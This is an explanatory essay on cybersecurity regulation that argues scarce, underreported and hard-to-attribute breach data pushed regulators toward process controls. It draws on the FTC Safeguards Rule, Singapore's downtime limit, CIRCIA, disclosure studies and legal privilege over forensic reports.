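# Why scarce security outcome data pushed cyber regulation toward process controls, and whether AI regulation faces the same pull

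## What is the difference between regulating security outcomes and regulating controls?

Cybersecurity regulation requires organisations to protect their computer systems and the data on them. A regulator can regulate outcomes, by setting a limit on how much failure it will tolerate and letting the organisation decide how to stay within it, or regulate controls, by requiring particular safeguards and procedures and checking that they are in place. Most cyber rules regulate controls. One explanation is that regulators never had good enough data on harm to regulate outcomes. If that is right, it also matters for AI safety rules, which are meant to prevent failures whose most serious forms have not happened yet.

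### Two American rules

*Poison Prevention Packaging*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), sets out a test for child-resistant packaging, such as the cap on a medicine bottle. Testers ask children aged between 42 and 51 months to open the package. At least 85 percent must still have failed after five minutes, and at least 80 percent after ten, even though an adult has by then shown them how to open it. The panel used to have a fixed size of 200. Testers now start with 50 children and add groups of 50, up to 200, only while the result remains unclear. On the five-minute test, a package tried by 50 children passes if three or fewer open it and fails if eleven or more do. With the full 200, it passes if 30 or fewer open it and fails if 31 or more do. Most packages must also be easy enough for 90 percent of a panel of older adults to use. The Consumer Product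 Safety Commission, which runs the scheme, does not specify a design, and the law forbids it from doing so.

The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, a typical cyber rule, covers mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and other financial firms outside the banking system. Under the eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, a lender must keep a written security programme, put a qualified person in charge of it, and base it on a risk assessment. A lender with data on 5,000 or more consumers must also put that assessment in writing, draw up an incident response plan and report to its board at least once a year. Firms already had to assess their risks before the amendment in the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), which added the duty to write the assessment down and the list of what it must contain. The programme must be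 "appropriate" to the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data, but the rule sets no limit on the number of records stolen. A lender may therefore comply throughout and still lose every customer file, or be in breach without ever having lost a record.

The lawyer Jim Dempsey drew much the same contrast, using the bottle cap and a cyber rule for pipelines. Dempsey (2022) observed in *Cybersecurity Regulation* that nobody seems ready to write a binding rule that firms must keep out 85 percent of attackers. Compliance would be hard to test because nobody can recruit a representative panel of attackers, as bottle-cap testers can with four-year-olds. Attackers also change their methods when a defence starts to work, while next year's four-year-olds will closely resemble this year's.

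### The terms, applied to one incident

In May 2021, criminals launched a ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline, using malicious software to lock its files and demand payment. The company took its 5,500-mile pipeline system offline for nearly a week, according to Dempsey.

That week of lost service is an **outcome measure**, a measure of the harm itself. Other outcome measures include the money lost and the number of people injured, which here was zero. A **process control** is a safeguard, procedure or plan whose existence an auditor can check. An auditor visiting Colonial a month before the attack could have asked for its access policy and incident response plan, and ticked both off if the company produced them. Those checks would not have shown whether the policy and plan were good or whether anyone followed them.

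The length of the shutdown is also a **lagging indicator**, because nobody could measure it until the harm was done. A **leading indicator** is a measure taken before harm occurs and meant to predict it, such as the share of a firm's urgent software flaws still unrepaired at the end of each month. Whether it does predict harm is an empirical question, and the same is true of process controls. Having a response plan helps predict future harm only if firms with plans go on to suffer less than similar firms without them.

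We also can't learn much from a single shutdown unless we know how many pipeline operators were running and for how long. That total operating time is the **exposure**, the denominator of the shutdown rate. Suppose a sector has 50 operators. One shutdown in twenty years would be a rate of one per thousand firm-years. One shutdown in two years would be one per hundred, which is ten times as high. The cap test fixes the exposure by giving every child the same ten minutes with the package.

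The cap test counts opened bottles rather than child poisonings, the harm that worries the Commission, so it is not strictly an outcome measure. **Performance-based regulation**, which sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the regulated firm, therefore does not have to wait for harm or count it. It needs a result that somebody can measure and that everyone accepts as closely tied to the harm. The regulators were able to set the original pass mark with little track record because they had a test they trusted. According to the Federal Register (1994), the original standard dated from before child-resistant packaging was in wide use, when there was no experience of such packages in ordinary homes to draw on.

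The Safeguards Rule is instead an example of **management-based regulation**, which requires a firm to assess its risks, plan and document, without setting a measurable result.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

These two families belong to a larger scheme by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who sorted rules by two questions. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, adapted his scheme for dangerous industries. The first question is whether a rule commands a means (do this, install that) or an end (achieve this, avoid that). The second is whether the command is narrow or broad. A narrow, or "micro", command deals with one contributor to the problem, such as a valve or a warning sign, while a broad, or "macro", command turns the firm's attention to the whole problem.

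Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, applied the scheme to cybersecurity. His *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (2023) illustrates a narrow end with a food standard that allows no more than 30 insect fragments or one rodent hair in ten grams of ground allspice. Cyber rules of that sort are scarce, but Singapore has one. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, limits unscheduled downtime at financial firms to a total of four hours per critical system in any 12 months (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management*, 2026). MAS has said that it takes supervisory action against banks that exceed the limit, according to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS Threatens Supervisory Action if Banks Exceed 4 Hours of Downtime*.

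With that, each cell can have a real occupant:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | US Safeguards Rule: require multi-factor authentication (two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a token) for anyone who logs in. Usual label: prescriptive. | Singapore: no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime per critical system in 12 months. Usual label: performance-based. |
| **Broad** | US Safeguards Rule: keep a security programme based on a risk assessment. Usual label: management-based. | Canada's financial regulator: establish "timely response, containment and recovery capabilities". Usual label: principles-based, or general duty. |

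The same American rule appears twice because regulators freely mix different types of command in one set of regulations. Even under the login requirement, the firm's qualified person may approve an equally secure alternative in writing.

The bottom right cell was the hardest to fill. The Canadian wording, which Healey quotes as an example of a very general rule, calls for firms to have capabilities, so it partly belongs in the means column. The Safeguards Rule includes a broad end, protecting customers' information against unauthorised access that could do them substantial harm, but only as an objective. The firm's binding duty is to have a programme "reasonably designed" to reach it. There are clearer examples outside cybersecurity. American employers must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure, and they face penalties when they do not.

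The National Academies and Healey define a broad command differently. The National Academies call a command broad if it aims at the ultimate problem, and their example, the fuel economy standard for cars, is an exact number. Healey calls a command broad if its wording is general, so an exact number would count as narrow. Singapore's limit is therefore plainly narrow by Healey's definition, which the table follows. One could argue that it is broad by the National Academies' definition, because a bank being down is what the regulator ultimately wants to prevent. That would move the limit one cell lower in the table. The choice of definition doesn't affect the argument about data, because the limit is a measurable end under both.

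### Why "performance-based" often means only "flexible"

The term "performance-based regulation" causes more confusion than the categories themselves. When the National Academies matched everyday terms to their scheme, that term fell under both narrow ends and broad means, which are opposite corners of the grid. Some professionals use it for a numerical limit, and others for a duty to write a plan.

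Part of the reason is that the phrase "performance-based" carries official approval. Bill Clinton told agencies in 1993 to specify performance objectives where feasible, and later presidents reaffirmed the preference. "Prescriptive", meanwhile, became a term that opponents use to criticize a rule. So a rule that gives firms room to choose gets called performance-based whether or not anyone will measure a result. Dempsey rightly thinks this misleads the public, because the term implies that a regulator is holding firms to a demonstrable level of safety when no such level exists. A management-based rule is also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since firms must do a risk assessment even if they may choose their own safeguards.

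Regulating ends does not guarantee flexibility, either. Coglianese (2019, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*) pointed out to US pipeline safety committees that if there is currently only one way to reach a required end, the rule leaves the firm no more freedom than an order to use that method.

Specialists disagree about how to classify real rules. A US directive for pipelines, since replaced, gave operators 15 days to install the most urgent software patches. Healey calls it one of the most performance-based cyber rules there has been, because the deadline is specific and anyone can check it. Dempsey counts the directive's patch deadlines among its most prescriptive parts. Dempsey's reading fits the scheme better, because a measurable rule regulates outcomes only if the thing measured is a result. Installing a patch is something a firm does, so a precise deadline for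 it still dictates means, much like an order to inspect equipment every six months.

### The scarcity explanation

Why, then, do so few cyber rules set a result? The scarcity explanation is the claim that cyber regulators audit controls because they lacked usable outcome measures. It has three parts:

1. **Unreported breaches.** Victims fail to notice many incidents and keep quiet about others, so any count of harm is too low by an unknown amount.
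2. **Uncertain causes.** Regulators often cannot establish which failure produced an incident, or which harm the incident produced. This is the problem of causal attribution, and it is separate from the problem of naming the attacker. Without an answer, a bad result may reflect poor security or bad luck.
3. **Rare severe events.** Losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Most firms will go years without one, whether or not they are well defended.

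Each of these problems makes it harder to set a pass mark for security outcomes. Underreporting makes incident counts unreliable, and missing information about causes makes it hard to hold a particular firm responsible. Bad incidents are also so rare that even a complete and well-explained record contains too few of them to tell good firms from lucky ones.

The argument that missing data pushed regulators toward controls has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, missing data caused the shift, and better data would bring regulators back to outcomes. In the weak form, missing data ruled out regulating outcomes, but regulators chose among the remaining options for other reasons. For example, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) cites differences between firms, as well as the difficulty of monitoring results, as reasons for rules that require firms to plan.

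If the strong form is true, regulators should require specific outcomes wherever a cyber harm is easy to measure, and to some extent they do. A bank can time an outage, and the measurable targets are for outages, both in Singapore and in the two-hour recovery target that US financial regulators set in 2003. Healey also makes this link, saying that recovery time is one of the few cyber outcomes that are easy to measure, and so one of the few that a rule has specified. If the strong form is true, we should also find that regulators complained about missing data when they chose controls, and changed their rules once the data arrived.

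The claim that scarce outcome data pushed regulators toward process controls would be weaker if regulators could have collected the data and did not try. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first issued the Safeguards Rule in 2002, but the duty to notify it of breaches took effect only in May 2024. That duty covers only breaches affecting at least 500 consumers. Under the eCFR text, a notice must include the number of people affected and a general description of the event, but not the money lost or the safeguard that failed. This shows that the data were missing, but it also suggests that the shortage was partly the FTC's own doing, which makes it a weak excuse for the rules the FTC wrote during those two decades.

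A case from Singapore is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the argument, that regulators settle for controls only until they have outcome data. In June 2026 MAS, which already had a four-hour limit on downtime in force, proposed that firms also keep a full inventory of their technology, maintain a register of risks, test changes to critical systems before making them, and hold offline or unalterable backups of crucial data. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS had observed that poorly managed system changes lay behind a significant number of incidents. It used this knowledge of causes to propose more controls, even though it could already measure the outcome. MAS also proposed to make firms count partial and intermittent disruptions, which some had been leaving out of their downtime totals. This is only one regulator, it was dealing with technology failures of every kind and not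 only attacks, and it kept the downtime limit.

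## How much cyber harm goes undetected, undisclosed or uncosted?

Singapore can set a limit on bank downtime because a bank's customers notice at once when its systems stop. Most cyber harm is harder to count. Before an incident can count towards an official loss figure, the victim has to notice it, tell someone outside the organisation, and estimate its cost. Some incidents go uncounted at each step, and they can differ from the ones that are counted.

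### Noticing

Data theft can be harder to notice than car theft, because an intruder who copies a customer database leaves the original in place. *Counting the costs*, a 2025 report on measuring cybersecurity from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this problem "silent failures".

Its example is SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Spies hid malicious code in an Orion update that went out to customers in late March 2020. Nobody discovered the campaign until December, so the spies may have been inside some networks for nine months or more.

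Nobody can directly measure how many intrusions are never detected. The nearest substitute is the average delay before discovery, which understates the problem because it leaves out intrusions that nobody ever finds. Evidence can also be lost before an intrusion is discovered. Zack Finstad of the technology firm Logically told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that a company may learn of an incident 60 days after it happened, while some of its systems keep records for only 30 days. The company may then know that somebody broke in but not what they took.

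Ransomware is harder to miss than spying or quiet theft, because criminals can't collect a ransom from a victim who hasn't noticed the attack. Counts of known incidents therefore overrepresent extortion and disruption.

### Telling

A company that detects an attack may not disclose it. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) investigates how much listed American companies were hiding from investors. Attacks that never come to light can't be studied, so the paper compares attacks that companies announced themselves with attacks that companies knew about but kept quiet until outsiders, such as customers or the hackers, revealed them.

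One study found 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies had disclosed 143 of them, withheld 47, and dismissed the other 86 as immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors. The study counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The retailer Target, for example, suffered a breach of 40 million customers' payment cards in November 2013 and told shareholders three weeks later, after third parties had discovered the breach.

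In the month after a company disclosed an attack, its shares fell by an average of 0.72 percent relative to the market, too little to distinguish from chance. In the month after outsiders exposed an attack that a company had withheld, they fell by 3.56 percent. Companies seem to have disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the more serious ones. Several earlier studies that found breaches barely hurt share prices may therefore have understated the harm, because they relied mostly on attacks that companies chose to disclose.

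Amir and colleagues also estimated when a manager does better to disclose an attack. Investors who hear nothing still allow for some chance that a company is hiding one, so they value its shares slightly lower. If they put that chance at 40 percent, and hidden attacks cost 3.56 percent of a company's value on average, silence lowers the share price by about 1.4 percent (40 percent of 3.56). The manager then does better to disclose an attack only if the news would lower the price by less than that.

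The researchers applied this reasoning in reverse. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cut-off, which makes the cut-off 1.44 percent, twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72 percent. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40 percent. This is the level of suspicion at which disclosure becomes worthwhile for a company, not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors seldom have grounds to be that suspicious of any particular company. The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption of even spread and on the small 0.72 percent fall.

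The finding that companies hide the worse attacks is firmer, but not by as much as the share prices suggest. Investors may be punishing the concealment as well as the attack, a problem Amir and colleagues acknowledge and try to correct for. Their other measures of severity give the finding weaker support. On an index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. By the companies' own estimates, withheld attacks did damage worth 1.81 percent of the company's market value, against 0.62 percent for disclosed ones, but those estimates existed for only 13 withheld attacks and 19 disclosed ones, and the gap could be due to chance. The attacks nobody ever exposed also may not resemble the 47 that came out. A theft of card numbers tends to come to light when criminals use the cards, whereas a theft of engineering designs may never do so.

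*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says companies probably withhold attacks because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. The study's evidence fits this explanation poorly. High-tech companies, used as a stand-in for companies at high risk of lawsuits, made up 22 percent of the disclosing cases but only 9 percent of the withholding ones. One possible explanation is that a company likely to be sued has more to lose from being caught hiding an attack. Another, which the summary also mentions, is that high-tech companies are better at spotting attacks quickly. Disclosing companies were also under more outside scrutiny, with an average of 14 stock analysts following them, against about 10 for withholding companies.

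None of this gives a reporting rate, because that requires a list of victims that doesn't depend on the victims coming forward. The FBI got one in 2022 by breaking into the systems of Hive, a ransomware group. Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department (2023). From late July 2022 until the following January, FBI agents could see whom Hive had attacked, and they secretly gave victims decryption keys to unlock their files without paying. Only about 20 percent of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in remarks covered by The Record's *We hacked the hackers*.

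The 20 percent figure isolates the second step unusually well, because ransomware victims know they were attacked. The share of incidents reported to the police is presumably lower for quiet theft, which many victims never notice. The figure covers only one gang's victims, and victims of other gangs or other crimes may report at different rates. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) describes it as an estimate that Wray gave at a press conference.

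### When fewer incidents look like more

A low reporting rate would be a manageable problem if it stayed the same. A regulator who knew that one victim in five comes forward could multiply by five. The trouble starts when the rate moves, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 500 | 375 |
| Share that victims reported | 20 percent | 40 percent |
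| Incidents the regulator sees | 100 | 150 |

Incidents fell by a quarter, but the regulator's count rose by half. The regulator couldn't tell from the count alone that it was misleading. To correct it, the regulator would need to know the reporting rate in both years. Police can learn that rate by infiltrating a ransomware gang, but they don't manage this every year.

A single company's record can also get worse if it buys better detection tools and becomes more open about what they find. A pass mark based on reported incidents would therefore reward companies for detecting and disclosing less.

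American officials have come close to this mistake. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for having no outcome measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for the strategy, replied that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general." The GAO had suggested some, including the number of incident reports companies would file under a new federal law. Scott (2024), in *Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity*, objects that a tally of reports doesn't measure harm. Another problem is that the tally would rise if the new law worked as intended and more victims came forward.

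The exchange is good evidence for one part of the scarcity explanation, because in it a government office says outright that it has no outcome measures. But it dates from 2024, and many control-based rules, including the original Safeguards Rule, are much older, so it can't show what regulators had in mind when they wrote those rules.

Even a complete count would need adjusting for exposure, which grows each year as more people, devices and money go online. The Atlantic Council cites a 2015 study by Eric Jardine, who adjusted cybercrime figures for the size of the internet and its number of users. Most of his adjusted measures had improved over time or at least not worsened. The right denominator depends on the harm. Losses per person make sense for fraud against individuals, while ransoms paid by businesses are better compared with the size of the economy.

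### Costing

A company that detects and discloses a cyberattack will probably still not say what it cost. Listed American companies disclose cyber incidents in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. When the Atlantic Council looked in early 2025, it found nearly 200 such filings, some compulsory and some voluntary, of which seven included a cost estimate.

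Victims can work out some costs fairly easily, such as a ransom, lost sales during a shutdown, or the bill for outside investigators. Stolen information is much harder to value because the harm depends on what the thief does with it. A list of phone numbers may be nearly worthless until a criminal matches it with email addresses and uses both to get past login checks. If a foreign intelligence service took the data, it may never have an observable price.

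Much of the cost of an incident also falls on people outside the company where it began. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. It wasn't an attack, but it shows how hard it is to trace losses through an economy. The insurance firm Parametrix put the total at $5.4 billion, including $860 million for airlines. Delta alone reported losses of at least $500 million. Either Delta suffered far more than its rivals or the two figures don't measure the same thing. Delta also reported its loss under a general heading rather than the SEC's heading for cyber incidents, so a researcher who searched only the cyber filings would have missed it. Insurers' claims records have gaps too, since they cover only policyholders and may leave out part of the loss.

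Because so little data is available, estimates of total losses vary enormously. The Atlantic Council collected six estimates for 2022, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the consumer website Comparitech, the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, the data company Statista, and Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cyber official.

| Source of the figure | Losses in 2022 | What it covers |
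|---|---|---|
| IMF | about $5 billion | Reported incidents |
| FBI | $10.3 billion | Reported incidents, United States only |
| Comparitech | $42.8 billion | Possibly a compilation of reported losses |
| Cybersecurity Ventures | $6.9 trillion | Worldwide estimate |
| Statista | $7.08 trillion | Worldwide estimate |
| Anne Neuberger | $8.4 trillion | Worldwide estimate |

The largest figure is about 1,700 times the smallest, partly because the estimates differ in scope. The FBI's total for one country is twice the IMF's total, which is possible only if they count different things, and the Atlantic Council found that the sources disagree even on what a cyber incident is. A narrow definition might cover only a hacked company's direct losses, while a broader one might add online fraud against individuals, stolen trade secrets and reputational damage.

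Differences in method probably explain most of the gap between these estimates. The IMF and FBI seem to have added up confirmed incidents, which gives a minimum. To reach trillions, someone has to estimate unreported harm or scale up a figure for one place to the whole world. Forecasting can also inflate a figure. The Atlantic Council's source for the Cybersecurity Ventures figure for 2022 is an article from November 2020, so the figure appears to be a forecast rather than a measurement. The Atlantic Council could find no forecaster who had revised a prediction as circumstances changed.

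Scaling up national estimates can produce badly misleading global totals. In 2012 a group of researchers that included the security engineer Ross Anderson multiplied British estimates of various crimes to get rough worldwide ones. They warned readers not to add these together, but journalists did. The researchers complained in 2019 that the resulting headline total for global cybercrime was essentially their figure for British income tax evasion multiplied by twenty, because tax evasion was the largest item in the table.

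A rough calculation suggests that under-reporting alone cannot explain the gap between loss estimates in the billions and those in the trillions. If victims reported only one dollar in five of American losses to the FBI, which applies the Hive reporting rate very loosely, true American losses would have been about $50 billion. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of the world economy, so worldwide losses might be $200 billion. That is about one-fortieth of Neuberger's figure, which would equal around a twelfth of everything the world produced that year. This correction is crude, and it would be too small if the largest losses are the ones victims hide. Still, most of the gap must come from broader definitions and bolder extrapolation, and a regulator could not easily defend those choices in a dispute with a company over whether it had met a target.

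### Two decades of reporting laws

Governments have tried to make businesses disclose breaches since at least 2003, when a California law began requiring them to tell residents if an intruder had obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. All fifty states now have a similar law. The purpose was to let people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card, and a business can help them do that without disclosing what the breach cost.

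Such laws seem to change how managers behave. In a separate study, Amir, Levi and Livne found significant insider trading after managers had learned of an attack but before the public had. Managers were less likely to trade in this way when state law clearly required them to report the attack.

In 2011, SEC guidance told listed companies to disclose to investors any attacks that did material damage, and most of the withheld attacks in the 2018 study happened with that guidance in place. Companies had considerable room to decide what was material. Since December 2023, a binding rule has required them to report a material incident under its own heading, usually within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company can hardly decide this without some idea of the damage, so the Atlantic Council argues that companies should already have the figures and that the SEC should require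 at least one follow-up filing with an estimate.

Neither approach gave the government an overall picture. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2024), the government had no mandate until 2022 to collect incident data reliably and on a large scale across critical infrastructure. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers sectors such as energy, health care and banking. Infosecurity Magazine quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

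More than four years later the duty is still not in force, because CISA has yet to publish the detailed rule it depends on. CISA issued a draft in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way as of 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), though many companies must report to other regulators.

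CIRCIA mainly addresses organisations' reluctance to disclose incidents. CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that don't report. Those that do report get some protection, since the public can't obtain their reports under freedom of information law and the government can't use the reports as evidence in enforcement actions. The law does much less about undetected incidents. The 72-hour reporting period begins only when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened, so one that never looks for incidents may never have any to report.

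The statute requires victims to describe the incident's impact on their operations and report the amount of any ransom paid. Those are outcome measures, or at least data that could be used to build them, but they don't add up to the total cost of an incident. Seventy-two hours is also too soon for most victims to know what that cost will be. The draft rule therefore requires supplementary reports as substantial new information emerges, until the incident is over. The Atlantic Council wants the final rule to also require at least one revised estimate of the impact, with an explanation of how the victim calculated it. It won't be clear whether CISA has agreed until it publishes the text.

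The short deadline is better suited to warning other potential victims than to measuring harm. CISA also appears to be prioritizing warnings. On 9 November 2026 it released a more detailed version of its voluntary reporting form. The new questions that MeriTalk describes are about how the attackers operated, such as whether they used malware or had help from an insider. CISA says the answers will help it link related attacks and alert others. That is a good reason to ask, but an agency that asks these questions can receive far more reports without learning much more about how much harm was done.

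Part of the data shortage is the government's own doing, as with the FTC's late and limited notification duty. Besides CIRCIA and the SEC's rule, the Atlantic Council lists federal reporting duties for defence contractors, telecoms carriers, health care organisations, mortgage lenders and others, and thinks that together these would be enough to start compiling proper statistics. But there is no consistent requirement to state the harm, and no single office collects the answers.

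Even with both in place, the early figures would be hard to use. When CIRCIA takes effect, reported incidents will almost certainly jump, whatever attackers are doing, for the same reason that the count rose from 100 to 150 in the example above. A regulator that wanted to base a target on these reports would first have to wait for the reporting rate to settle, and would need an independent way to tell that it had.

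## Why is it hard to link a breach to a failed control?

Even with a complete list of incidents and their accurate costs, a regulator would not know which safeguards to require or which companies to hold responsible. The regulator would also need causal attribution, which links failures to incidents and incidents to harm. Security specialists usually use "attribution" to mean naming the attacker, which matters more to prosecutors and diplomats than to regulators. A regulator often does not need the name, because a weak login system needs the same repair whoever broke in through it.

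Investigators can identify an attacker without finding the cause of the breach. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had been reading other organisations' email, including mail at the US State and Commerce departments. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that somebody has already logged in, and used it to forge those confirmations. According to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to study major incidents, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key.

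### Several failures, several owners

The board did establish that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had left it active for longer than it should have. The key was for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business mailboxes too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did because it had paid extra for detailed logs.

If Microsoft had either retired the key or fixed the flaw, the stolen key would not have worked against the State Department. The breach required both lapses, so two statisticians who each had to record one cause per incident could reasonably choose different ones.

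The case also shows why it can be unfair to judge organisations by their own results. The State Department lost the email because of its supplier's mistakes, and an auditor could have found all the department's own controls in order. SolarWinds customers let the spies in by installing a software update, something security rules generally require.

Attackers also make the link harder to establish because they look for whatever a control fails to cover. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, discuss a test of Cyber Essentials, a set of basic safeguards that British firms need to win certain government contracts. The testers drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand and found that 137 of them could affect four imaginary companies. The safeguards fully or partly dealt with 98.5 percent of the 137. But real attackers only ever exploit around 5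 percent of known flaws, and they choose those that give them the best return for their effort rather than picking at random. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many real break-ins the safeguards would prevent, particularly as it also assumed that firms install patches promptly.

Tracing harm forward from a breach is no easier. In *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), the law professor David Thaw recalls that when his bank called urgently to replace his compromised credit card, he could learn only that a payment processor had suffered a massive breach. Stolen cards are among the easier cases, since banks can look for a shop or processor that the affected cards have in common. Names, birth dates and social security numbers are harder to trace because they stay useful to criminals for years, and thieves may have taken the same person's details from several companies. When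 the Government Accountability Office examined 24 large breaches in 2007, it found evidence of resulting fraud in four. In 18 others, nobody had found a clear link to identity theft, though there may have been one.

### What lawyers keep off paper

The people who best understand a breach are usually the forensic investigators the victim hires to work out how the intruders got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what happens to their findings, drawing on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

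In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material that a party prepares because it expects to be sued. Breached companies try to bring the investigation under both protections by having an outside lawyer hire and direct the investigators. Courts don't always accept this. In January 2021 a federal court in Washington refused to protect a breach report because the company had obtained it in the ordinary course of business (Baker McKenzie, *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases*, 2021).

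Lawsuits after data breaches have increased sharply since 2020, and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* suggests that a California privacy law may be the reason. The law lets each person claim $100 to $750 in statutory damages without having to show what the breach cost them.

Many lawyers have concluded that it is safest not to have a written report on a breach. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer had received written reports in about three-quarters of cases until a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand one over in 2020. After that, the lawyer went without a written report in at least three-quarters of cases.

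Lawyers help shape the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs", and one investigator spent two or three days arguing over whether a report could describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the victim had strong defences, and less willing when its defences were very poor or a lawsuit looked likely. So even a researcher who obtained every existing report would see too few of the breaches in which a missing control mattered most.

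Insurers, who pay for much of the clean-up, almost never see the written findings. They usually get a phone call with the lawyer instead, and several complained that the answers were inaccurate or not detailed enough to improve their models. They mostly accept this because a disclosed report could help plaintiffs win lawsuits that insurers would also have to pay for, and because demanding reports might drive customers away.

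Regulators got more information about a breach when they had power over the victim. A state insurance regulator could usually get it by threatening to revoke an insurer's licence, but many lawyers thought FTC requests weren't worth complying with. Another regulator said that forensic reports were rarely available but often weren't needed to establish whether a company had broken the law. That makes sense when the offence is lacking a required control, because an agency can check for the control without knowing what caused the breach. A regulator enforcing an outcome rule would need forensic evidence more, at least if the rule excused companies that were unlucky.

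The same caution affects documents that companies write before any breach. Lawyers told the researchers that they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels (quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*). The Safeguards Rule requires many firms to put their risk assessment in writing, so the document the rule relies on may omit the worst risks.

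Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. But the payment card industry shows that the secrecy isn't inevitable. Its contracts require a breached firm to let in a certified investigator and share the findings with the industry's standards council. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar legal requirement. Victims would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis, and in return their incident response work would stay confidential.

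A government can also investigate breaches itself, as it does plane crashes. The United States tried this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in May 2021. The board began work in February 2022, with members from government and industry but no power to compel anyone to give evidence. It completed three reviews, which covered the Microsoft intrusion, a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, and a loose group of hackers known as Lapsus$. It never reviewed the SolarWinds campaign, although Biden's order had told it to start there. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The three reviews could explain how particular breaches happened, but they were far too few to show whether companies with a given control suffer fewer breaches.

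### How a good control can look harmful

Comparing companies that have a control with companies that don't can give a regulator the wrong answer, even if every number is right. The comparison needs a long list of incidents, but it doesn't require an explanation of each one.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 firms, a control halves a firm's risk of a breach. Attackers heavily target 1,000 of the firms, and each of these has a 10 percent annual chance of a breach without the control. Because they know they are at high risk, 800 of them adopt it. The other 1,000 firms attract little attention from attackers and each have a 1 percent annual chance of a breach without the control. Only 100 of them adopt it.

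| | Firms | Annual risk | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted, with the control | 800 | 5 percent | 40 |
| Heavily targeted, without it | 200 | 10 percent | 20 |
| Lightly targeted, with the control | 100 | 0.5 percent | 0.5 |
| Lightly targeted, without it | 900 | 1 percent | 9 |
| **All firms with the control** | 900 | 4.5 percent | 40.5 |
| **All firms without it** | 1,100 | 2.6 percent | 29 |

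Suppose a security control helps every firm that adopts it and reduces breaches from 110 a year to about 70. Firms with the control may still suffer breaches at a rate about 70 percent higher than firms without it, because the firms that attackers most want to break into are also the most likely to protect themselves. Statisticians call this confounding. Woods and Seymour note that banks and other financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls.

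In the invented example, firms with the control have half the risk of other firms in their group, so the regulator can see the control's effect by comparing firms within each group. But sorting firms into groups requires knowing how heavily attackers target each one. Thaw argues that nobody can collect that information, partly because defenders can't recognise every attack while it is under way.

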